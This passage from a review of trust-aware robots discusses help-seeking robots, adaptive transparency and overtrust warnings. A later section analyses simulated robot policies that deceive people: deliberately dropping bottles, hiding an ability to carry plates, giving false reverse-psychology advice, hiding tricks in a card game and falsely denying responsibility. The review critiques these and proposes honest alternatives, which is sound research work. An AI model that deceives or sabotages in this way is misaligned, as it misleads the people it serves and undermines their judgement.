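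The researchers then had 18 new people supervise the robot under the trust-based policy and under a policy that never asked for help, with 20 easy and 20 hard objects each time. The median score was 84 with the trust-based policy and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). Average scores on a trust questionnaire were also higher after the trust-based policy, at 50.7 against 44.9 (p = 0.034). Unlike Chen and colleagues' robot, this robot seems to have increased trust as well as performance.

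The gain in points is larger than the model can explain. The model predicts an average of about 76 points for never asking. Even if every supervisor always had high trust, the expected score would be only about 79. People may have responded to requests in ways the model doesn't capture, but luck could also have contributed, since a failure scores 7 points less than a success.

The researchers chose "never ask" as the comparison because, when trust was ignored, attempting a hard object was worth an average of 1.02 points and asking for help was worth 1. Always asking for help with hard objects would have been almost as good by this calculation, and it might have prevented many of the same failures and interruptions without estimating trust.

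### Linear dynamics and predictive control

Supervisors often have other work to do. In a second version of the task, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had people keep a cursor inside a moving ball while they supervised the robot. The model tracks trust and engagement in this second task as continuous numbers. The rule for trust is

expected trust = 0.92 × previous trust + effect of the latest event

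For hard objects, the effect is 0.78 after a success, −0.43 after a failure and 0.52 after a request for help. An interruption has an effect of −0.12. From a trust level of 7, a success raises expected trust to 7.22 and a failure lowers it to 6.01.

The researchers interpret the positive figure for requests as evidence that asking can increase trust. In their equation, however, a request increases trust only when trust is below 0.52 ÷ 0.08 = 6.5. If trust is 7, a request lowers it slightly, to 6.96. Participants' average ratings were mostly between 6 and 7.4, so for many of them a request would have barely changed their trust.

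Engagement affected reliance more than trust did. For a hard object,

probability of letting the robot continue = S(0.20 × trust + 0.40 × engagement − 2.7)

With trust at 7 and engagement at 8, this is 0.87. It falls to 0.75 if trust drops by four points, and to 0.57 if engagement drops by that much instead. A supervisor who is busy with the ball may leave the robot alone because she isn't watching it closely.

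The robot estimates the person's hidden trust and engagement with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about both and gives more weight to those that fit the person's interruptions and tracking scores. It then uses model predictive control to choose an action. Before each object, it plans five trials ahead and carries out only the first action of the best plan.

This method can handle continuous states that would make a POMDP much harder to solve. But it plans as if its current estimates were exact and the future would follow the average course, so unlike a POMDP planner, it cannot choose an action in order to learn about trust. Under the resulting policy, the robot asks for help with hard objects when engagement is low. When engagement is higher, it asks only if trust is below a threshold, which falls as engagement rises.

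| | POMDP | Predictive control |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | High or low | Continuous |
| People whose data trained the model | 33 | 11 |
| Trust ratings used in training | No | Yes |
| People in the test | 18 | 5 |
| Median score with the trust-based policy | 84 | 65.75 |
| Median score when the robot never asked | 69 | 57 |

The scores in the two columns are not comparable, because the second experiment had fewer objects and added points for tracking. The second experiment had only five participants, so its result is tentative. They interrupted the robot 16 times under the new policy and 23 times when it never asked, but a robot that asks more often makes fewer attempts that anyone could interrupt.

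### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work has not yet been tested in a closed loop. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted a similar hidden-state model to data from 16 people. It estimated a 0.94 probability that people began with low trust, whereas the estimate for supervisors of the grocery robot was a 0.82 probability of beginning with high trust. A robot that carried its starting belief from one task to the other would therefore begin with a badly wrong estimate. Campagna and colleagues, who studied the robot that poured from one beaker into another, plan to use their trust estimates to adjust the robot's movements but have not yet tested this.

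*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes a framework in which search-and-rescue robots would measure trust throughout a mission and keep it high enough for the task. When trust is too low, the robot could try to raise it, or hand more control to a person so that the task requires less trust. The grocery robot takes the second option when it asks for help, which can be useful even if trust doesn't change.

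*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) reports a closed-loop test of a system that tracks something narrower than trust, namely how strongly a driver expects an automated car to give way. In a driving simulator, 30 people repeatedly met an automated car that was trying to merge into their lane. The system estimated this expectation from their driving and the positions of the cars. Drivers who expect the car to give way can exploit this by refusing to let it in.

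Each person drove through 20 encounters with each of three controllers. One made the car predictable and accommodating, and another made it assertive and hard to predict. The third made the car assertive if fewer than three of the last five merges had succeeded or if the driver seemed to expect the car to give way, and accommodating otherwise.

Drivers gave way significantly more to the switching controller than to the accommodating one, and about as much as to the assertive one. On a scale from 1 to 7, median trust was 5 for the accommodating car, 3 for the switching car and 2 for the assertive car. Switching therefore increased cooperation but substantially reduced trust, though less than constant assertiveness did. The experiment had no car that switched styles on a fixed schedule, so it cannot show how much the estimate of drivers' expectations contributed. Mun and colleagues also ran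 their controller on a real vehicle, but report no trust ratings from that demonstration.

A robot can also learn when to ask for help without estimating trust at all. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a policy on records of 134 simulated exploration runs. From the robot's recent progress and a map of its surroundings, the policy learned to recognise when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and when help was likely to be useful. Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot as it explored outdoors, while they also checked photographs of objects that it had detected. Each person completed a ten-minute session under each of three conditions:

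| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The fixed rule sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The learned policy led to significantly more exploration than either alternative and the lowest workload, but trust did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.331).

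Jiang and colleagues did not compare their policy with one that also estimated trust, so estimating trust might have improved the results further. But their policy is a harder baseline to beat than a grocery robot that never asks for help. Researchers could test whether trust estimates improve performance by giving two robots the same information about the task and the likely value of help, and letting only one estimate the supervisor's trust.

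## Can a system correct trust by changing its explanations, warnings or caution?

The table-clearing robot reordered its work to suit a person's trust, but many machines cannot. A threat detector has to assess each photograph as it arrives, and a car has to cross whichever junction comes next. These machines can still change how much evidence they show, when they warn the user and how cautiously they move.

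Extra evidence takes effort to read, so a system that adjusts how much evidence it shows has to account for users' workload as well as their trust. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a POMDP that tracks both and tested it on people searching simulated buildings.

### Light or heavy armour?

Participants completed three missions online, each with 15 buildings to search as quickly as possible. Any building was equally likely to contain gunmen or to be empty. Before each search, the participant chose light or heavy armour, which determined how long the search would take:

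| | Light armour | Heavy armour |
|---|---|---|
| No gunmen | 3 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Gunmen | 23 seconds, including 20 to recover from an injury | 7 seconds |

A robot surveyed each building first. It recommended heavy armour if it detected gunmen and light armour if it did not. It was right 70% of the time, but participants didn't know this figure. The display had three levels of transparency:

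- low, which gave the robot's finding and its recommendation;
- medium, which added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed;
- high, which also added seven thermal images from inside the building, so that participants could look for gunmen themselves.

In the model, trust and workload are each either low or high. Both can change with every recommendation, depending on which armour the robot recommends, whether its previous recommendation was right and how much the display shows. The system observes whether the person complies and how long they take to respond. It assumes that compliance depends only on trust, and that response time depends only on workload.

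The researchers fitted the model to data from 196 people. In the fitted model, people complied 98% of the time when their trust was high and 0.3% of the time when it was low. They responded in about 0.7 seconds on average under low workload and 3.0 seconds under high workload.

With such extreme probabilities, a single choice almost entirely determines the estimate of trust. If high and low trust are equally likely at first, one act of compliance raises the probability of high trust to 0.997. "High trust" in this model therefore means little more than having just complied. Someone who wore heavy armour in every building, whatever the robot recommended, would seem to gain and lose trust repeatedly. The researchers fitted the model without trust ratings, so the ratings could not correct this.

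### Why more transparency can hurt

The thermal images can prevent injuries, but they take time to examine. The time penalties show when that is worthwhile.

When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen. Following the recommendation takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9.0 seconds on average, compared with 7 for heavy armour. When the robot recommends heavy armour, following it takes 7 seconds and ignoring it takes 17 on average. Someone who sees only the recommendation should therefore always wear heavy armour, since trusting the robot's reports of "no gunmen" adds an average of two seconds.

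If the images always reveal whether there are gunmen, the average search after a recommendation of light armour would take 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2 seconds, which is 4.8 seconds less than following the robot blindly. After a recommendation of heavy armour, it would take 5.8 seconds, only 1.2 seconds less. If examining the images moves a person from low to high workload, it adds about 2.3 seconds to their response. Under these assumptions, the images are worth showing with a recommendation of light armour but not with one of heavy armour.

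In most situations, high transparency was also the level most likely to turn high trust into low trust. Akash and colleagues explain that the images let people recognise the robot's mistakes, so this loss of trust could be useful. They also cite earlier research suggesting that extra detail can distract people from critical information, or reduce their trust if they cannot interpret the detail.

Showing too little can also cause problems. People whose workload was already high were more likely to stay that way with the low-transparency display than with the medium one. The researchers suggest that the low-transparency display gave them too little information to decide, so they hesitated longer.

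### Three adaptive displays against fixed ones

To choose the transparency level, the researchers combined two penalties, both measured in seconds:

total penalty = w × search time + (1 − w) × response time

Search time includes any time spent recovering from injury. With w = 0.50, a second lost through the wrong choice of armour counts the same as a second spent deciding, which matches the participants' goal of finishing quickly. With w = 0.91, a second of search time counts about ten times as much as a second of response time, and with w = 0.95, 19 times as much.

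The researchers tested all three policies in two further online experiments. In one, 100 people used the policies with weights of 0.50 and 0.95 and a display fixed at high transparency. In the other, 97 people used the policy with a weight of 0.91 and displays fixed at medium and high transparency.

| Weight on search time | How the display adapted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Mostly medium transparency, never high | Between fixed low and fixed high on both decisions and speed |
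| 0.91 | High transparency when high trust was very likely | Better decisions than fixed medium, but slower responses |
| 0.95 | High transparency more often | Closest to fixed high |

Among the fixed displays, people made the best armour choices with high transparency but responded faster with low or medium transparency. All three adaptive displays fell between fixed low and fixed high in both accuracy and speed, so a designer can use the weight to trade one against the other.

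These results don't show that estimating trust helped. A display that showed the images for a random half of the buildings would probably also fall between the two extremes. A tougher comparison would be a display that showed the images with every recommendation of light armour and never with a recommendation of heavy armour. That rule follows from the time penalties and needs no estimate of trust or workload.

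The model may also have poorly predicted how people would react to an adaptive display. Akash and colleagues had fitted it to missions in which transparency stayed the same, whereas the adaptive displays sometimes changed transparency from one building to the next. They acknowledge that these changes may themselves have affected trust and workload.

### Highlighting hazards for drivers

A driver supervising an automated car has less time to study extra information than someone choosing armour. *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020) models a car that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches and takes over if necessary. The display could overlay the driver's view of the road with red boxes around vehicles and blue boxes around pedestrians.

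Sixteen people each supervised eight simulated city drives of four to five minutes, half of them with boxes. Ten of the participants provided usable eye-tracking data. The model infers trust from whether the driver takes over, and workload from whether the driver looks at the road, vehicles, pedestrians, the pavement or something else. It treats widely spread gaze as a sign of high workload. Unlike the armour model, it allows trust and workload to affect each other.

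In this study, the car's reliability counted as high if it stopped more than 15 metres before the stop line, medium if it stopped 5 to 15 metres before it, and low if it stopped closer than that or beyond the line. In simulations of the fitted model, trust usually fell more slowly with the boxes than without them, but workload was the same or higher.

The researchers then calculated a policy for matching trust to reliability. The policy gains a point when trust and reliability are both high or both low, and loses a point when one is high and the other is low. Medium reliability scores nothing. The policy shows the boxes whenever reliability is low. When there are no pedestrians, it shows them at high reliability only if workload is low, and at medium reliability only if workload and trust are both low. When pedestrians are present, it sometimes shows the boxes even if workload is high.

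The policy shows the boxes when reliability is low, which is odd because it is supposed to make trust low then, and in the fitted model the boxes helped to keep trust high even in that case. The researchers argue that the boxes help drivers make informed decisions, but the boxes marked other road users and gave no direct information about where the car would stop. Assumptions in the planning may also have contributed to the policy's choice. The planner gave little weight to anything more than about three seconds ahead, and treated low, medium and high reliability as equally likely at every step of a 25th of a second.

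Akash and colleagues had not yet tested the policy with drivers, so we don't know whether it would improve drivers' trust or their decisions to take over.

### Warning people who rely on a machine too much

People may ignore information that is always on the screen. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada describe a system that interrupts only when a person's choices suggest that they have misjudged the machine. It detects overtrust when someone leaves a task to the machine but would be more likely to succeed by hand, and undertrust when someone works by hand but the machine would be more likely to succeed. It then presents a "trust calibration cue" to prompt the person to reconsider.

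The experiment tested only overtrust. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and checked for potholes, either by examining a photograph themselves or choosing automatic inspection. Automatic inspection was 90% reliable for the first six checkpoints. A thunderstorm then reduced its reliability to 50%, and an on-screen indicator showed the change. The instructions gave the average success rate of manual inspection as 75%.

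The system gave a cue when a participant chose automatic inspection during the storm for at least the second time in three checkpoints. Four groups each received a different cue, and a fifth received none. The verbal cue was "This choice might not be a good idea."

| Cue | People | Inspected by hand before the storm | Inspected by hand during the storm | Correct during the storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
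| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Verbal message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |

(The figures for the storm cover the last six of the 15 checkpoints analysed.)

The group without cues did not change its behaviour significantly when the storm began, despite the reliability indicator. All four groups with cues inspected significantly more checkpoints by hand than before, but during the storm only the verbal group inspected significantly more than the group without cues. The verbal group was also better at distinguishing potholes from undamaged road, with a sensitivity score of 0.92 compared with 0.38.

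Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the verbal group's 12-point advantage is close to what we would expect from how often it inspected by hand. Inspection by hand was right about 86% of the time during the storm. People who inspected 63% of checkpoints by hand and left the rest to the drone should be right about 73% of the time, compared with 58% if they inspected 22% by hand. Each person contributed only six inspections to this comparison, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement.

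The analysis included 116 of the 194 participants. The other 78 strayed from the route and did not inspect enough checkpoints in time. If the cues affected who finished, the comparisons between groups could be biased.

Time pressure, more than overtrust, may also explain some of the reliance on the drone. Participants had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints. The researchers expected travel to each checkpoint to take 10 seconds, an automatic inspection 10 and an inspection by hand 15. Inspecting every checkpoint by hand would therefore take 550 seconds, so participants had good reason to use automatic inspection sometimes, even if they knew it was less accurate.

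The detection rule can also misclassify low self-confidence as overtrust. For example, a participant may correctly believe that the drone is right 50% of the time but wrongly expect to be right only 40% of the time by hand. Choosing the drone then makes sense to them, and a warning about the drone would not correct their low estimate of their own accuracy. Williams and colleagues track self-confidence separately in their penguin-game model, which might identify such cases, but they left designing a policy to correct trust and self-confidence to future work.

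The verbal message was close to an instruction, so participants may have obeyed it without changing their trust in the drone. The experiment did not measure trust separately from choices. It also had no group that received the same message only once, when the storm began. The system already relied on information that people would do better than the drone, so it could have recommended inspection by hand then without monitoring their choices.

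In simulation, poorly timed messages can make performance worse than sending none. In *Simulation Evidence of Trust Calibration*, Herse, Vitale and Williams (2024) simulated people working with a recommender system. A POMDP estimated their trust and chose whether to show a disclaimer, request additional information or do neither. Accuracy was highest with the POMDP, lower with a system that never did either, and lowest with one that chose at random. Real users may respond to disclaimers and requests differently from simulated ones.

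### A robot that becomes more cautious

A robot can also respond to a loss of trust by changing how it moves. Xu's thesis describes OPTIMo and also presents Trust-Aware Conservative Control, which limits how quickly the robot can change its actions after the supervisor's trust falls.

Xu expected the limit to help in two ways. If the robot is moving erratically because its camera picture is blurred, the limit smooths its movements. If the robot is heading in the wrong direction, its hesitation may prompt the supervisor to take over and correct it.

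Suppose noise in the picture makes a drone's steering command alternate between 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right. A limit of 5 degrees per step would remove most of the swinging. But if the coastline bends sharply, the same limit would make the drone turn too late unless the supervisor stepped in. Caution therefore helps with noise but may make a correct manoeuvre worse, and the robot can't determine which problem it has from a fall in trust alone.

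The robot's hesitation could also lead the supervisor to take over, which may lower OPTIMo's trust estimate further and make the robot still more cautious. A designer could prevent this by treating the hesitation as an external cause of the intervention, like a switch to a new boundary.

Xu tested the controller in a user study with a simulated drone and in a field trial with an electric all-terrain vehicle, using both objective measures of efficiency and users' own assessments. Xu reports that "trust-seeking" robots made teamwork more efficient in both settings. These robots can also learn from the supervisor's corrections, so an overall gain does not show how much the added caution contributed. Smoother steering could be useful regardless of the supervisor's trust, so a robot that is always equally cautious is an important comparison.

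### What should the system aim for?

Akash, Reid and Jain (2019), in *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback*, found that a policy aimed only at high trust and low workload led to more injuries than one that also penalised injuries and unnecessary use of protective gear. They used an earlier version of the building search, in which participants chose whether to wear the gear. The first policy had a penalty of 1 point for low trust and 1 for high workload. The second had the same penalties, plus 25 points if the person wore gear unnecessarily and 250 if they were injured.

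Each of the 81 participants first completed a mission in which transparency varied at random, then used both policies in random order. People had significantly fewer injuries with the policy that included performance (p = 0.0017), but took longer to respond (p = 0.0008). The number of correct decisions did not differ significantly. People therefore seem to have avoided some injuries, which added two minutes each, but used the gear unnecessarily more often, which added ten seconds each time.

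The policy that aimed for high trust did not significantly increase compliance. Both policies shortened missions compared with random transparency, but the random mission always came first, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement. Random transparency is also a weak baseline if badly timed changes are worse than no changes, as in Herse and colleagues' simulation.

Matching trust to reliability sounds more sensible than simply increasing it, but the right response also depends on the cost of mistakes. In the two versions of the building search, a person should follow a report of "no danger" only if the chance of hidden danger is small enough to justify the time saved:

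| | 2019 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Search without protective gear, or with light armour | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Search with protective gear, or with heavy armour | 15 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Extra time after an injury | 120 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Robot's actual reliability | 80% | 70% |
| Reliability above which following "no danger" saves time | 92% | 80% |

Complying with a robot that was right 85% of the time would be worthwhile in the 2020 version but not in the 2019 version, so someone who judged its reliability perfectly would be right to respond differently in each. In the experiments, neither robot was reliable enough for its "no danger" reports to be worth following without more evidence. Any policy that increased compliance with those reports would have wasted time on average, even if people had ended up with an accurate view of the robot.

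Aiming directly for team performance takes these drawbacks into account, and is probably the best of the three targets when designers can state the drawbacks clearly. They still have to decide how much a wrong decision matters compared with a slow one, as the weights of 0.50, 0.91 and 0.95 show. They must also decide whether to count effects beyond the current mission. A policy judged only on today's search time isn't penalized for tiring the user or leaving them with a false impression of the robot.

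The framework Webb and Hunt proposed in 2026 aims for sufficient trust, and how much is sufficient depends on the situation. A slow rover mapping an empty building might need little supervision if the team trusts it, while an unreliable drone near civilians should hand more control to a person. When trust is too low, the system could raise it or hand over control. It could also reduce trust by giving timely warnings when the robot's abilities no longer suit the task.

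If the target is a minimum level of trust, the system can stop intervening once trust is high enough. But a team can trust a faulty drone enough to send it out, so this target also requires a check on whether the drone deserves that trust. Webb and Hunt's warnings partly provide that check. Webb and Hunt give no general formula for the minimum level, but a designer could sometimes calculate it from how bad the possible outcomes would be, as with the grocery robot's threshold for attempting a hard object.

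Webb and Hunt also describe an experiment in which 22 people each worked with two robots. Changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. The system might use this correlation to monitor trust without interrupting the mission, but the experiment does not show that people would work better with robots that acted on the measurement.

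## When does managing trust become manipulation?

If a robot earns points only for task results, its planner will raise or lower a person's trust, whichever earns more points. Nothing in this scoring discourages the robot from misleading people, and in several simulated tasks the highest-scoring policy misleads them.

### Dropping bottles on purpose

Chen and colleagues simulated a table-clearing robot that had a 90% chance of dropping the wine glass and could also fail on purpose with any object. If the person didn't step in, the robot's attempt to move the glass was worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so stepping in was much better.

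The robot reached for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person took the can, trust was probably already low, and the robot went straight to the glass. If the person let it continue, the robot dropped the bottles on purpose. This lowered trust enough that the person would probably take over when the robot reached for the glass.

Sabotage lost few points because the researchers had cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. Dropping all three bottles lost at most 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass. At the original reward, the increase would have to be about 38 percentage points.

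Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. Chen and colleagues calculated both figures from their learned model and did not test deliberate failure on people. The model assumes that a deliberate drop lowers trust exactly as an accidental one would, so the simulated people never become suspicious. The comparison also doesn't show how much the deliberate failures improved the score, because it doesn't include a robot that pursued task reward without them.

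### Hiding an ability to get help

A robot can also mislead people to do less work. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) analyse a robot and a person who take turns carrying up to two plates to a table. Each gains a point for every plate on the table, whoever brought it. Each also incurs an effort penalty for carrying *n* plates, which is 0.2*n*² points for the robot and 0.25*n*² for the person. The person doesn't know the robot's penalty.

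If the robot hides nothing, it carries two plates on each of two trips. It scores 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, and the person scores 4 without carrying anything. Now suppose the robot brings only one plate on the first trip. A second plate would add 1 point but also three times the robot's effort cost, so leaving it behind makes sense only if that cost is above one third. A person who assumes the robot is hiding nothing concludes that it finds plates hard to carry, and brings two. The robot now scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, a gain of 0.4, and the person scores 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2, a loss of 2.

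A "trusting" person here is one who assumes that the robot's actions are not meant to influence them, which is a narrower meaning than in the rest of the literature. A suspicious person sees through the trick if they are already fairly sure that the robot's cost is low, but still ends up carrying the plates if they have little idea of the cost.

Losey and Sadigh did test a related trick on people. Ten volunteers each balanced a simulated pendulum with a robot that was rewarded both for keeping it upright and for keeping them involved. In half the trials, the robot pushed the pendulum off balance at the start. Participants did significantly more of the work in those trials, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. Their agreement that the robot wanted to keep it upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale, even though the robot was rewarded for doing so. They felt they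 understood the robot about equally well in both conditions (5.45 and 5.05), so being misled did not noticeably reduce their confidence.

The researchers suggest using such behaviour in rehabilitation, where patients may let a robot do too much. In another of their simulations, two partners pushed a table, and the robot's misleading start reduced the total cost for both. Exploiting someone's trust therefore doesn't always leave them worse off by the measure the planner uses.

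### Bad advice for contrary people

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* examines a robot that gives misleading advice. In the simulation, a robot scans 15 sites and tells a person whether to put on protective gear before entering each one. Trust follows the Beta model, and the person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust. The researchers compared two models of what the person does when they don't follow the advice. In the disuse model they use their own judgement, and in the reverse-psychology model they do the opposite of what the robot advised.

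Suppose that the robot is certain a site is safe and that trust is 0.3. In the simulation's units, entering a safe site costs 6 points without gear and 50 with it. Under the reverse-psychology model, the expected costs are

honest advice ("no gear"): 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 50 = 36.8

false advice ("wear gear"): 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 6 = 19.2

False advice therefore works better, and when the site turns out to be safe, trust falls and the next piece of false advice is more likely to work. A trust level of 0.1 is as useful to this robot as one of 0.9, because either way the person takes the intended action 90% of the time.

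The planner even chooses false advice when trust is exactly 0.5. In the simulation, a success adds 10 to alpha and a failure adds 20 to beta. If both start at 50, good advice raises trust to 0.55 and false advice lowers it to 0.42. False advice gives the robot more control because it moves trust further from 0.5.

Under the disuse model, honest advice always makes the right choice more likely, and the robot did not mislead anyone. A robot that expects the wrong kind of person does badly, as the average scores show for an accurate robot and an initial trust of 0.33 (scores closer to zero are better):

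| Robot's reward | What it expects distrustful people to do | Score if they do the opposite | Score if they use their own judgement | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | The opposite | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Task only | Use their own judgement | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |
| Task plus trust bonus | The opposite | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |

With the task-only reward, assuming that people are contrary gains 110 points if they are and loses 98 if they aren't, so it increases the average score only if at least 47% of people are contrary.

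People seem unlikely to do the opposite of what a system recommends when they distrust it. The paper cites research on reverse psychology between people, but its own results are all simulated. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) reports data from real users of a similar advice system. In one condition, 24 people rated their trust at 0.42 on average, so the reverse-psychology model would predict that they followed about 17 of 40 recommendations, but they followed 28. The comparison is rough because trust ratings are not probabilities, but the result fits people who fall back on their own judgement better than people who do the opposite.

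### Can a reward for trust prevent manipulation?

The bonus in the last row of the table is one proposed remedy. The robot earns extra points whenever its advice turns out to be right, starting at about 30 points for the first site and shrinking to 0.04 for the fifteenth. With this bonus, the robot gives honest advice early in the mission at most levels of trust. At the last site, it still misleads people who distrust it, because the bonus has almost vanished and there is no later site where trust could be useful.

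The size of that bonus was a guess. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, show how to choose one that limits the loss in task performance. They give every state of trust a value, called its potential, and after each round they add

bonus = 0.9 × potential of the new state − potential of the old state

where 0.9 is the discount factor. Over a mission of N rounds, the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted bonuses add up to

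0.9^N × final potential − initial potential

The initial potential is the same whatever the robot does, so only the final one can favour one policy over another. The new best policy has the highest total of task reward and bonuses. Its task reward can therefore fall short of the original best policy's by no more than the extra bonus it collects. If the designer will accept a loss of at most ε points, the potential can be alpha multiplied by

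ε ÷ (0.9^N × N × w_s)

Alpha can grow by at most N × w_s, so the extra bonus can never exceed ε.

The proof assumes that the number of rounds is fixed and that the person's way of responding to the robot never changes. Someone who discovers the manipulation and stops listening would violate the second assumption. To apply the proof, the robot must also know how strongly successes and failures affect the particular person's trust.

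More importantly, the guarantee limits the loss in task performance but not how often the robot may mislead. In simulations with contrary people, Guo and colleagues found that a limit of 30 points made the robot honest in more situations, and a limit of 300 made it honest in most. The larger limit is almost three times the loss from the worst possible outcome at a single site, which is 110 points.

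Rewarding a robot for being trusted can also teach it to mislead people when they won't find out. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulates a card game in which an opponent may lie about the cards he puts face down. The robot knows whether he has lied and advises its teammate whether to challenge him. The simulated teammate tends to do the opposite of what the robot advises when trust is low. The title refers to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, which here means estimating how much the teammate trusts the robot.

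If the opponent has lied, the robot can say "don't challenge" so that its distrustful teammate challenges. The cards are then turned over, and the teammate sees that the advice was wrong. If the opponent has been honest, the robot can say "challenge" so that the teammate doesn't. The cards then stay face down, so the teammate never learns that the advice was wrong.

| Robot's reward | Successful tricks that the cards exposed | Successful tricks that stayed hidden | Teammate's accuracy |
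|---|---|---|---|
| Team performance only | 3,484 | 454 | 74% |
| Performance plus trust | 1,338 | 1,547 | 68% |
| Performance, plus trust only when trust is low | 192 | 1,468 | 63% |

Yu and colleagues consider the third policy the best balance between trust and performance. It used fewer tricks in total but more than three times as many hidden ones as the policy that ignored trust. Its accuracy was also barely above the 61% that the teammate achieved with random advice.

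Designers can restrict the robot's options instead. Chen and colleagues' robot could drop bottles deliberately only because the researchers had added that action. Designers can likewise prevent an advice system from giving false advice by requiring its recommendation to match its best estimate. In the gear simulation, this requirement would lower the score by about 110 points if people really were contrary, and would not lower it if they used their own judgement.

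### Is it ever right to mislead someone?

The case for deliberate failure is that it can prevent harm. Someone who wrongly trusts the robot with the glass will see it broken, and dropping three bottles to prevent that does little harm by comparison. Technology and Society gives a stronger example, a rescue robot that deceives a panicking person to calm them and so improve their chance of survival. It contrasts this with Kant's view that lying is fundamentally wrong.

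The main objection is that deception takes away people's ability to judge for themselves. The dropped bottles lead the person to the right decision about the glass, but by making them believe, falsely, that the robot is bad at handling bottles. They may go on moving bottles themselves for months, and the planner doesn't count this extra work. They also can't challenge the robot's reasoning, because they don't know it dropped the bottles on purpose.

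In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher distinguishes deception about the outside world from deception that hides an ability or internal state the robot has. He argues that the second kind is more serious and amounts to betrayal. Dropping bottles on purpose and leaving a plate behind are both examples of the second kind, while false advice about gear is deception about the outside world.

A useful test is whether the method would still work if the person knew about it. Moving the bottles first and the glass later passes this test, because each success is real evidence about the robot, even if only weak evidence about glasses. Deliberate drops and reverse psychology fail it. Selective information is harder to classify. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a system can change someone's decision by choosing what to disclose, even when every fact it discloses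 is true.

Systems that try to raise trust can also end up misleading people. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, people whose trust was high kept it after a failed delivery with probability 0.88 if the robot denied responsibility, 0.83 if it gave a short explanation and 0.67 if it apologised and promised to improve. The study had only 16 participants, so the first two figures are practically equal, but a planner rewarded for keeping trust high would still choose denial, whether or not it was true. For people who had already lost trust, denial did not help and a long explanation worked best. In *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022), 227 people watched videos of a robot, and its faults barely reduced trust if it could speak, even without an excuse.

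### Honest alternatives

Chen and colleagues' arm failed on purpose partly because it couldn't talk. A robot with a speaker or a screen could warn people that it usually drops glasses. If 83% of people then took the glass themselves, the average loss from the others would be about 0.17 × 7.8 = 1.3 points. That is slightly better than the −1.36 that deception achieved, even before counting any points for the can and the bottles. The warning would also give people an accurate view of the robot's abilities. Nobody has tested such a warning in this task, and some people might ignore it.

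For people who distrust good advice, the robot could show the evidence behind it, or give advice that suits their priorities better. Bhat and Shi's system inferred how much each user cared about avoiding injury compared with saving time. When the system started with no information about these priorities, adopting the user's priorities raised average trust from 0.42 to 0.65, with no significant change in team performance. When it started with a good estimate from earlier users, adapting to the individual made no difference to trust.

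Honesty can reduce a team's performance when a robot can reveal its abilities only through its actions. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, had 13 people build towers with a robot arm that could either lift any block or only small ones. The pair scored 0.5 points for choosing the same size of block, lost 0.5 for choosing different sizes and gained only 0.1 for a taller block. The robot's best strategy was therefore to behave the same way whatever it could lift. People scored higher with a robot that did this than with one whose choices revealed its ability, and had no clear preference between them. They identified what the first robot could lift only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 75% for the second. The experiment did not include a robot that announced its ability at the start, which would have informed people without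 using up a move.

### Consent to being monitored

A person who agrees to work with a robot hasn't necessarily agreed to let it infer their trust from their gaze, heartbeat or steering. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on how people view hidden monitoring. Each of 498 people read one of three stories. In the first, a care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon. In the second, a shop robot complains of feelings it doesn't have. In the third, a cleaning robot secretly films a guest in a rented house.

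Participants rated the secret filming as the most deceptive and approved of it least, and they often blamed people other than the robot. They generally approved of the lie to the patient. The stories differ in many ways, so the reaction to the filming may have more to do with privacy than with deception, and none of the stories involved estimating trust. Still, a hidden trust estimator would be more like the cleaning robot's secret filming than the care robot's lie.

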